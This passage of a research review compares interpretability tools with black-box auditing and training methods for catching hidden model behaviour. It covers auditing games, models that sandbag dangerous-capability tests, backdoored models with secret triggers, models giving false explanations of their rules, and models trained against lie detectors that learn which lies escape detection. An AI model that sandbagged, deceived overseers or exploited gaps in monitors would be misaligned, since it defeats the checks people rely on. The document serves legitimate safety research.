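White-box tools therefore helped on average only with the models that were easiest to audit, and on those models text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and from penalties, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent perform worse. This is the study's most discouraging result for interpretability, because an auditor would most want help from a model's internals when the model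 hides its behaviour this well. The result is almost as discouraging for black-box tools, whose large advantage also came mostly from the models trained on documents.

### Why good tools did not always help the agent

Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper model fixed this by trying many different prompts without relying on the agent to supply them.

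Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misconduct it hadn't engaged in. The agent pursued these confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Summaries from Petri, a black-box auditing program that had already held test conversations with each model, also distracted agents. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found some behaviours that ordinary chat didn't reveal, but missed others that it usually did.

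The remaining difficulty was getting from a clue to the right idea. For the model that hard-codes answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already suspected tampering would have recognised the clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. For a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and its success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But on this model the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

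A stronger agent would probably waste fewer clues, so these results may underestimate what white-box tools can contribute. It would also think of better prompts, which would help the black-box tools. The researchers filtered the output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before giving it to the agent, using 12 of the models for development, because the unfiltered output was too long and noisy for the agent to use.

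### Models that explain themselves falsely

An auditor who can get the truth by asking has little use for white-box tools, and a comparison can mislead if it doesn't control for this. A tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule that the model would have described anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, express the point as an inequality. Let D be a record of a model's past decisions, V its own explanation of them and W the output of a white-box tool. Then:

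0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I / 2)

A is the highest possible accuracy in predicting the model's answer to a new question from the information in brackets. I is how much information W gives about that answer beyond what D, V and the question already give. If a truthful explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. To raise accuracy by ten percentage points, a tool has to supply at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats of information. For comparison, complete uncertainty between yes and no is about 0.69 nats.

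To measure the benefit in practice, the researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Each copy learned its own hidden rule, which used between one and four of the ten. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and a rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different items, such as the user's authorisation and trust score.

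An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the other 90. In most cases, it also saw either the model's explanations or the output of one tool. The table gives its average accuracy, with a margin of error of about two points for each figure.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Truthful models | Models with no explanation | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
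| The model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how much the decision would change if each item in the input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined version of this method. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the model influence one another. Asking the models worked best when they were truthful. When they gave false explanations or none, gradients and relevance patching were the only white-box tools that reliably helped, with relevance patching adding about four or five points.

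Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. Every input mentions the level of oversight, so a tool that shows which concepts are active will usually find "oversight" whether or not the rule depends on it. Gradients show whether the decision depends on it. After controlling for an item's identity and value, whether the item was part of the rule explained a further 56 percent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2 percent for scores based on the logit lens or sparse autoencoders. An auditor using either of those two tools could therefore mistake a concept that is active in the model for one that affects its decision.

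A gain of four or five points is modest, and some of it may be achievable without examining the model's internals. A simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees consistent with the ten examples reached 78.5 percent on the misleading models, almost as high as relevance patching. However, the program was built with knowledge of the rule's form, which a real auditor would not have. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, and gained only another one or two points.

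White-box evidence was more valuable when other evidence was scarce. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points on the models that were misleading or gave no explanation. The accuracy figures greatly understate how well it identified the items a rule used, because the investigator still had to guess exact thresholds from a few examples. Knowing the items would be enough for many safety questions. For example, a developer who learned that a model's decision to break a rule depended on whether logging was on would not need to know the precise threshold for risk.

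### Models that hide what they can do

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperforms on purpose could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic built around this problem.

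A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were underperforming. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The red team had trained both to imitate the answers of a much weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. For example, when Cedar was asked to count the musical instruments in a list of eleven, its reasoning led to an answer of eight. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, as Oak did, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

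The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, and classified only Oak correctly. It declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. It was 95 percent confident that Yew, an honest model, was underperforming. Yew was a copy of the weak model that the blue team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Reading transcripts and trying prompts had worked much better in a practice game, where the honest models had no odd habits and the underperforming ones made mistakes that looked less natural.

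Cedar's activations did contain evidence against it. The blue team had trained probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to be honest from those of a model told to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But the same kind of probe also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and on Oak the probes didn't work at all. These white-box probes had found something that Cedar's behaviour concealed, but the blue team couldn't tell at the time that they were right, so it didn't act on the result.

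In a second phase the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It mainly trained a model on a single correct solution and measured how much the model's score improved. Cedar improved greatly on many tasks, and the team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25 to 96 percent. The team got only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train any model on the hacking challenges where Oak underperformed. Later analysis found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 points. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on difficult science questions. The technique therefore restored hidden abilities more reliably than it identified the models hiding them.

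This technique is ordinary training, which requires control of the weights but no examination of what they compute. It was the most useful tool in the game. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers for the near term, but warn that a model trained to underperform in response to a trigger may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. The red team also trained the models to underperform directly, so they had no need to plan their mistakes in their written reasoning, where today's models might reveal such plans. One blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

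### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

In all these experiments, researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, and how they planted it can decide the result. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Some models were still far easier to interpret than others with the same quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the interpretability tool and the base model.

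Two results suggest that the standard methods of training quirks into models make auditing too easy. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models, but only 16.3 percent of the time after the researchers used text from those models to teach the same quirks to a different base model. The researchers suspect that the usual training text has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, and that the second model learns the quirk without those traces. When they worked a quirk into the data from a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, the oracles succeeded only 10.8 percent of the time. Most of the successes also depended on comparing a model with a version from before the quirk, which an auditor of a leading model often does not have. The models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the effect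 sizes may not carry over to larger models.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model and so make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined the released *Pando* models and found that the models had lost some of their conversational ability and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what was lost. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most. *Pando*'s poor result for that tool may therefore partly reflect damage to the models.

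They then trained models to make biased medical judgements, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor examine 163 versions. For the racial bias, all three white-box tools they tried improved on conversation alone. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering made the auditor less accurate. Conversation worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Making the models more realistic had no consistent effect. The Jacobian lens showed more of the bias in race-biased models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less in gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they give no reason to expect that a single correction could turn results on planted behaviours into estimates for natural ones.

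A more direct approach is to start with behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

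The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used in audits. None of the three tools improved its predictions about either model studied. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings overnight and found no benefit.

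All three tools had helped to expose planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think these are easier to expose because they often show up as something out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may be active when nothing in the conversation suggests it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the conversation, as the name "max" was, so seeing the concept in the activations adds little to reading the text. The auditor still needs to know whether the name caused the mistake. The natural language autoencoders stated such a cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. *Pando* found the same weakness. The experiment didn't include gradient methods, which did better in *Pando*.

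The result covers only behaviours whose causes the researchers could confirm by editing a prompt, and nobody needs a white-box tool for those. Auditors most want such a tool for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model misbehaved less because it internally classified the situation as a possible test but didn't write this down. The tools' failure on the easier questions makes their answers harder to trust on questions that can't be checked, though it doesn't prove that they fail on those too.

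Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested explanations for a model's behaviour. Defenders of the tools often say they are meant to do this, and that other methods can then confirm the explanations. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may still save time by drawing attention to the right guess, but these cases don't show that they find explanations nobody would otherwise consider.

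### If written reasoning becomes harder to read

Black-box methods do well in these comparisons partly because models' outputs reveal a lot about them, but that could change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organisations, described the chance to monitor written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that on hard enough tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, so a monitor can read steps the model depends on. It adds that developers could lose this opportunity by changing what they reward, or by adopting designs in which the model reasons in its activations and writes little down.

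The same paper proposes using another AI model to track two properties of written reasoning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning that led to the answer. A monitor needs both, because clear text can leave out a crucial step. Training pressure on written reasoning puts coverage at particular risk.

Written reasoning already gives an incomplete account of why models behave as they do. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their search on models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning misrepresented the cause. In its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for thoughts about tests or graders that the models hadn't written down, and warned about how far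 to trust most of the findings. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become even less informative.

If he is right, white-box tools will have more to find, but that alone doesn't make them more valuable. Let r be the share of dangerous behaviours that monitors catch by reading what a model writes, and w the share of the remaining behaviours that white-box tools catch. The share that white-box tools add is:

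(1 − r) × w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 80 percent and w is 20 percent, so white-box tools add 4 percent. If r falls to 30 percent and w stays the same, the tools add 14 percent, and the case for working on them is more than three times as strong. If the change in models that lowers r also lowers w to 5 percent, the tools add only 3.5 percent, less than the original 4 percent.

w might fall for two reasons. First, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and both lenses turn activations into words, and researchers developed them on models that do much of their reasoning in words. A model trained to reason in its activations might use intermediate steps that no word describes well. Second, researchers would lose a way of checking their tools. When a probe flags possible deception today, they can look for signs of it in what the model wrote. Without written reasoning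 to check, they would more often be in the blue team's position with Cedar, where they had a correct warning but couldn't tell it from a false one.

Some white-box tools depend less on words. In *Pando*, relevance patching was almost as accurate on misleading models as on truthful ones, because it didn't use their explanations. But it only had to estimate how much each of ten named items in the input contributed to a decision. A model that reasoned at length in its activations would base much of its decision on intermediate results that have no names. Probes don't need readable reasoning either, but they do need labelled examples.

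A forecast that reasoning will become unreadable therefore justifies moving a researcher to interpretability only if interpretability tools will work on models that reason that way. Researchers could test this now by planting the same behaviour in two versions of a small model, one that reasons in words and one that reasons in its activations, and auditing both with the same tools. If the tools do about as well on the second version, the case for more interpretability work becomes much stronger. If they fail, laboratories have a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable, and researchers have a reason to develop different tools before models that reason in their activations become common.

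## Whether interpretability competes with the other methods or improves them

In the auditing games, white-box and black-box tools did the same job, so every improvement in black-box tools left less for white-box tools to find. Methods related in this way are substitutes. They are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Let V be the safety benefit of whatever is in the brackets, I interpretability and M one of the other three methods. The two are complements when:

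V(I and M) − V(M) > V(I)

Two methods are substitutes if using both brings less benefit than the sum of what each brings alone, and complements if it brings more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversarial training alone brings 5 units of benefit and interpretability alone brings 2. If the two together bring 12, interpretability adds 7 units for a laboratory that already does adversarial training. If they bring 5.5, it adds half a unit. Ranking the methods by what each achieves alone gives the same order in both cases, so a funder also needs to know how they combine.

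### One-off studies and permanent parts of training

In 2020, alignment researchers distinguished two ways interpretability could help other methods. It can answer a research question, such as whether the honest side wins in a particular debate setup. Researchers need that answer only once, so they can spend months on it. Interpretability can also become a permanent part of training, where it has to run on every example with little compute and without a person reading each result. Probes meet these requirements, but tracing a mechanism neuron by neuron does not.

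Process-based training could benefit from the first kind of help. The training removes the incentive to influence later results, but Byrnes worried that a model might come to care about the future anyway. Hubinger suggested inspecting a model for myopia, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a human overseer would answer, rather than by the output's consequences. He thought myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of deception, and it would rule deception out, because a model that doesn't care what happens later has no reason to deceive its overseers. Researchers could then use interpretability to check whether process-based training had made a model myopic, as it is supposed to.

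### Attacks on activations instead of inputs

Ordinary adversarial training has to produce the inputs that trigger bad behaviour. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example where this is impossible. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge that nobody has solved. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write that input until someone finds them.

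Paul Christiano, who mentored Hubinger's work, proposed that the adversary should only have to describe such a situation, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version an overseer estimates two probabilities for each description α, and training reduces the largest product:

penalty = max over α of P(α arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

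If the factors have a 10 percent chance of appearing while the model is in use, and the model would then misbehave 90 percent of the time, the penalty is at least 0.09. The overseer has to work out the second probability from the model's internals, because the input doesn't exist yet and the model can't be run on it. Hubinger concluded that the approach should mostly work if a capable model can be made transparent enough for this, and otherwise has little chance. This kind of adversarial training therefore needs interpretability, but of a kind close to the detailed understanding that researchers don't yet have.

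Latent adversarial training needs much less. It keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but searches over changes to activations. In the version developed by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each prompt x comes with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. One part of the model, f, turns the prompt into activations, and the rest, g, turns activations into an answer. With L as the loss, training repeats two steps:

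1. Find the change δ, within a size limit, that makes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) as small as possible. This pushes the model towards the bad answer.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that it gives the good answer despite the change.

The researchers usually attacked four layers spread evenly through the network, and mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability.

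They tried this on five models that gave harmful help whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword, and trained them without access to the keyword. On a scale where higher scores mean safer answers, one model scored −12.9 when its keyword was in the prompt. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The attacks greatly improved the results for all five models, whereas preference training alone strengthened the hidden behaviour in one of them. Adversarial training failed on a similar problem in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment because testers never found the real cue. Latent attacks may be able to imitate a cue's effect by changing the model's activations, even when nobody knows the cue.

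Training against latent attacks also made Llama 3 8B harder to jailbreak. Attacks that forced the opening words of its answer succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, 13.5 percent after training it to refuse, and 6.8 percent when that training included attacks on its activations and on its internal encoding of the input. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

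The researchers still needed examples of harmful answers, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The training may also suppress abilities without removing them. After the researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, repeated retraining on two examples restored about 75 percent of the lost performance on average, and still restored about 60 percent when the forgetting had been trained with latent attacks.

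Running these attacks doesn't require understanding the activations, because the search only calculates which changes make the bad answer more likely and follows them. The results are therefore better evidence for giving adversarial training access to a model's internals than for doing research to explain those internals.

### Labelling training data with a lie detector

A probe for deception could flag lies that a judge would otherwise reward, but the model might then learn to evade detection by the probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI studied when each outcome occurs, using about 65,000 examples that each contain a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

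They trained a probe on 5 percent of the examples, for which they supplied the right labels, and used it to help label the rest. Simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average:

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the reward for telling the truth only if t is below one third. Yet models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85 percent of their answers even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the data, because they had learned which kinds of lie it missed.

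| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning lets the model try several answers to each question, so it can discover gaps in the detector. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of answers written beforehand, which gives the model little chance to explore. With realistic detectors, it kept the rate of lying below 25 percent. The rate of lying also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting from an honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a very weak one led to undetected lies about 90 percent of the time.

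Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches over 90 percent of lies, training that limits exploration, a strong penalty for drift, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. Leading laboratories may find this advice hard to follow, because they train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with increasingly weak penalties for drift. Larger models make lie detectors more accurate, but in these experiments a more powerful model of the labellers' preferences generally led to more lying, presumably because it represented the detector's gaps more precisely. The lies were also simple, each contradicting something stated earlier in the conversation.

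AI-assisted feedback becomes more useful with a good lie detector but can become harmful with a mediocre one. Raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent could matter far more when the detector is used in training than when it only raises alarms, because it may determine whether training produces an honest model or one that is good at lying.

### Blocking a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, the method from Casademunt and Juang's project, uses interpretability in training without asking a probe to score the model. Researchers first find a direction v, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. While the model trains, they delete that direction from its activations h:

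h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), deleting the direction v from h leaves (0, 4), which carries no information along v. The model can't use the concept during training, so it has to learn another way to get the training examples right. Researchers stop deleting the direction once training is over. If the concept was "this is a training environment", the finished model should not have learned to behave well only when it recognises a training environment.

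*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the opposite technique, in which researchers add a steering vector for a trait while training the model on data that would encourage that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model's parameters don't have to change to produce it, and the trait should disappear when the vector is removed.

Both techniques depend on finding the right direction. If the model also represents the training environment in a way the researchers missed, it can still learn from that representation, and training will favour it. Better tools for finding concepts would therefore improve ordinary training directly, at least for concepts someone has thought to block.

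### Whether to train on the signals used for checking

Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He objects that the model may learn to evade the tools without behaving any better, and developers would then lose their best way of noticing the problem. Amodei wants to keep interpretability as a test set for the same reason. Those who disagree would use the tools to steer training away from producing models that are skilled at deception.

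Both effects matter because the chance of releasing a dangerous model unnoticed is d × m, where d is the chance that training produces a dangerous model and m is the chance that the check misses such a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 10 percent and m is 20 percent, so the risk is 2 percent, and that training on the check cuts d to 4 percent. If m stays at 20 percent, the risk falls to 0.8 percent, but if m rises to 80 percent, the risk grows to 3.2 percent even though fewer models are dangerous.

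*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, rated the risk that a model would exploit helper systems as low to medium for auditing tools and high for learned reward models. The ratings are subjective, but they suggest that a model is more likely to exploit a probe when a developer uses it as a source of reward instead of an auditing tool.

Hubinger described a less intense use, in which an overseer inspects the model at intervals. If the overseer finds a problem, developers can go back to a version from before it appeared and change the training. This gives the model much less to learn from than a score at every step, but developers still weaken the test if they keep retrying until a model passes. If each attempt produces a dangerous model with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰,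 or about 64 percent.

Experiments on small models suggest that m need not rise much. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a probe choose the least and most toxic of five replies, then trained a model to prefer the least toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent, and a new probe trained afterwards could still detect toxicity, with an AUROC of 0.93. When a classifier that read only the text chose the replies, toxicity fell to 11 percent, but a new probe reached only 0.77. Keeping probes out of training may therefore not be enough to keep them effective, because training on outputs also changes the model's internals. This evidence is thin, since Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once, on a model with a billion parameters.

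*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for improving behaviour. At each step the model wrote answers, and training pushed its activations towards the side of the probe's boundary that indicated harmless or honest text. A penalty limited how much its answers to ordinary requests changed. When the researchers left the probes unchanged, the activations crossed the boundary but the model still helped with harmful requests, as Mowshowitz would expect. When they updated the probes after every step, the boundary moved with the activations and the behaviour improved. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the design of the probes, with no loss of general ability.

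The training worked less well for harmful requests. Asked how to make a bomb, one model called a "bomb" a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, and many of their replies were broken text. Penalising activations steers a model away from harm but doesn't show it what a good answer looks like. Human or AI feedback can do that, so the researchers suggest combining the two. In their comparison, probes could also partly replace direct preference optimization, doing better when labelled examples were scarce and about equally well with 5,000 pairs. *Features as Rewards* (2026) similarly replaced an expensive outside judge with internal features, using them to reward a model for avoiding and correcting false statements.

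New probes, trained after the experiment, detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as probes had in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. But the researchers tested the new probes on labelled examples from the same source as their training data. A model can represent the difference between honest and dishonest text in such examples while disguising the lies it tells for its own reasons. Retraining a probe to catch those lies would require labelled examples of them, which are hardest to get when a model deceives well.

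The researchers agree with Nanda, who argued in 2026 that using internals in training deserves more study. A stronger test would train a model organism with a hidden aim against one set of probes, then give a different set of tools to auditors who don't know the aim. If the auditors found the aim as often as they did before the training, a laboratory could train on some signals and reserve others for audits. If they found it less often, every probe used in training would also make the reserved tools less useful.

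## How much effort each method already receives

Interpretability can make other methods work better, but the value of hiring one more interpretability researcher also depends on how many there are already. AI companies publish little about how they divide their safety staff, so most figures for the whole field are outsiders' estimates.

### Estimates of staff

The most detailed estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research agendas. For many agendas, it gives a range for the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. Its compilers spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects.

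Some agendas have their own pages on the review's website. *Reverse engineering*, which covers most of ambitious interpretability, gives a figure of 100 to 200 researchers. *Pragmatic interpretability* and *Other interpretability* each give 30 to 60, and *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which covers supervising strong models with weaker ones, gives 2 to 20. The table shows these agendas alongside those closest to the other methods.

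| Agenda | Closest method | Full-time researchers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Ambitious interpretability | 100–200 | Includes some work on alignment audits |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Interpretability | 30–60 | Names the same ten people as "other interpretability" |
| Other interpretability | Interpretability | 30–60 | Names the same ten people as "pragmatic interpretability" |
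| Iterative alignment | All three training methods | More than 500 | Also covers ordinary product training |
| Synthetic data for alignment | AI-assisted feedback | 50–150 | Shares papers with other agendas |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | AI-assisted feedback | 2–20 | Includes the study of debate and other oversight games by Engels and colleagues |
| Using AI to solve alignment | Process-based training and AI-assisted feedback | No estimate | Combines MONA with debate |
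| Safeguards | Adversarial training | 100 or more | Mostly filters and monitors placed around a model |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | None of the four | 10–100 | A simpler alternative to some interpretability |

Arb Research lists the same people under the two smaller interpretability agendas, so it probably counts them twice. Counting them once gives a total of 130 to 260 interpretability researchers. The real number is probably higher, because Arb Research lists lie detection and sparse autoencoders separately, in a section it says "isn't very conceptually clean".

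Iterative alignment is the largest agenda by far, but its headcount is also the hardest to interpret. It covers the teams at most laboratories who train models that have already learned to predict text, and much of their work would happen even if nobody worried about deception or loss of control. Interpretability has at least as many researchers, even on the lowest estimate of its size, if no more than a quarter of 500 such people work on problems relevant to this comparison, but it is much smaller if most of them do.

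Counting papers instead of staff would give a different ranking. Arb Research lists 30 works under reverse engineering and 18 under iterative alignment, although iterative alignment has several times the staff. Companies don't publish much of their work on training, while an academic who finds out how a small model does addition will normally publish the result.

Process-based training in MONA's strict sense may have the fewest researchers. The agenda that contains it lists twelve works, of which five have "debate" in their titles and only MONA is about this kind of training. Papers on scoring the steps of a mathematical solution are more common, but few of them describe methods with the same safety benefit.

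All these numbers are growing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) fitted an exponential curve to its own counts and found that the technical safety workforce grows by 21 percent a year, enough to double it in a little over three and a half years. Interpretability is one of the three largest categories in the analysis. Another is a miscellaneous category that includes both adversarial robustness and scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves). Because those two are grouped together, the analysis can't show whether interpretability is larger than either one.

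Money and compute are harder to trace than people. Arb Research cites £1.3 billion as Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024, but this leaves out most of the real cost, including the compute for Gemini. Headcounts probably understate the resources that go into the training methods, because reinforcement learning on a leading model takes far more compute than fitting a probe to stored activations. But some interpretability tools also take a lot of compute, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which require training two copies of a model.

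### How researchers ranked the problems

For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical problems most deserved more money. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements about an area:

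- **Importance:** solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth with 19.7 (4.67 × 4.22), behind predicting which abilities appear as models grow, testing for help with weapons of mass destruction, and evaluating deception and related behaviour.

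Respondents considered eight research areas highly important but did not expect $10 million to advance them much in two years. These included two interpretability areas, mechanistic understanding of models and finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for such areas. They recommend tools for scalable oversight to funders with less than $10 million to spend in the next two years.

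The exact ranking means little, because the average area received only about five ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have dropped from 21.3 to 19.8 and its rank from first to third. Interpretability's low tractability rating deserves more attention, because it probably came from people close to the work. Respondents chose the categories they knew well, and O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them because they had written leading papers in each area. But the survey closed before most of the recent results on steering, audits and readable neurons, and its two-year limit counts against research that would take longer to produce results.

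If a researcher costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 20 researchers for two years. Hiring them would increase the number of people working on reverse engineering by 10 to 20 percent, but it would at least double the number working on weak-to-strong generalization. The large size of the interpretability field may be part of the reason $10 million seems to buy little progress there.

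### Anthropic's transfer of staff

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

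According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group alone is at least as large as Arb Research's lower estimate of the number of people working on reverse engineering in 2025.

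It is unclear how many of them will work on each method. "Alignment" could include interpretability, but some of them will work on security, since Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur also describes efforts to improve the company's reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. People who used to build training systems are well suited to that work, so the transfer has probably added more to the training methods than to interpretability. A funder who relied on the 2025 figures would underestimate how much effort the training methods now receive.

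### Whether companies will pay for the other methods anyway

A common argument for spending grants on interpretability is that companies will fund the other methods themselves. AI reviewers catch bugs in code that customers rely on, and feedback on reasoning steps has improved models' mathematics. Interpretability has less obvious commercial value, so it depends more on people who care about safety. Arb Research's lists of funders support the claim that companies fund the other methods, since they give "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment and of the agenda that includes debate and MONA.

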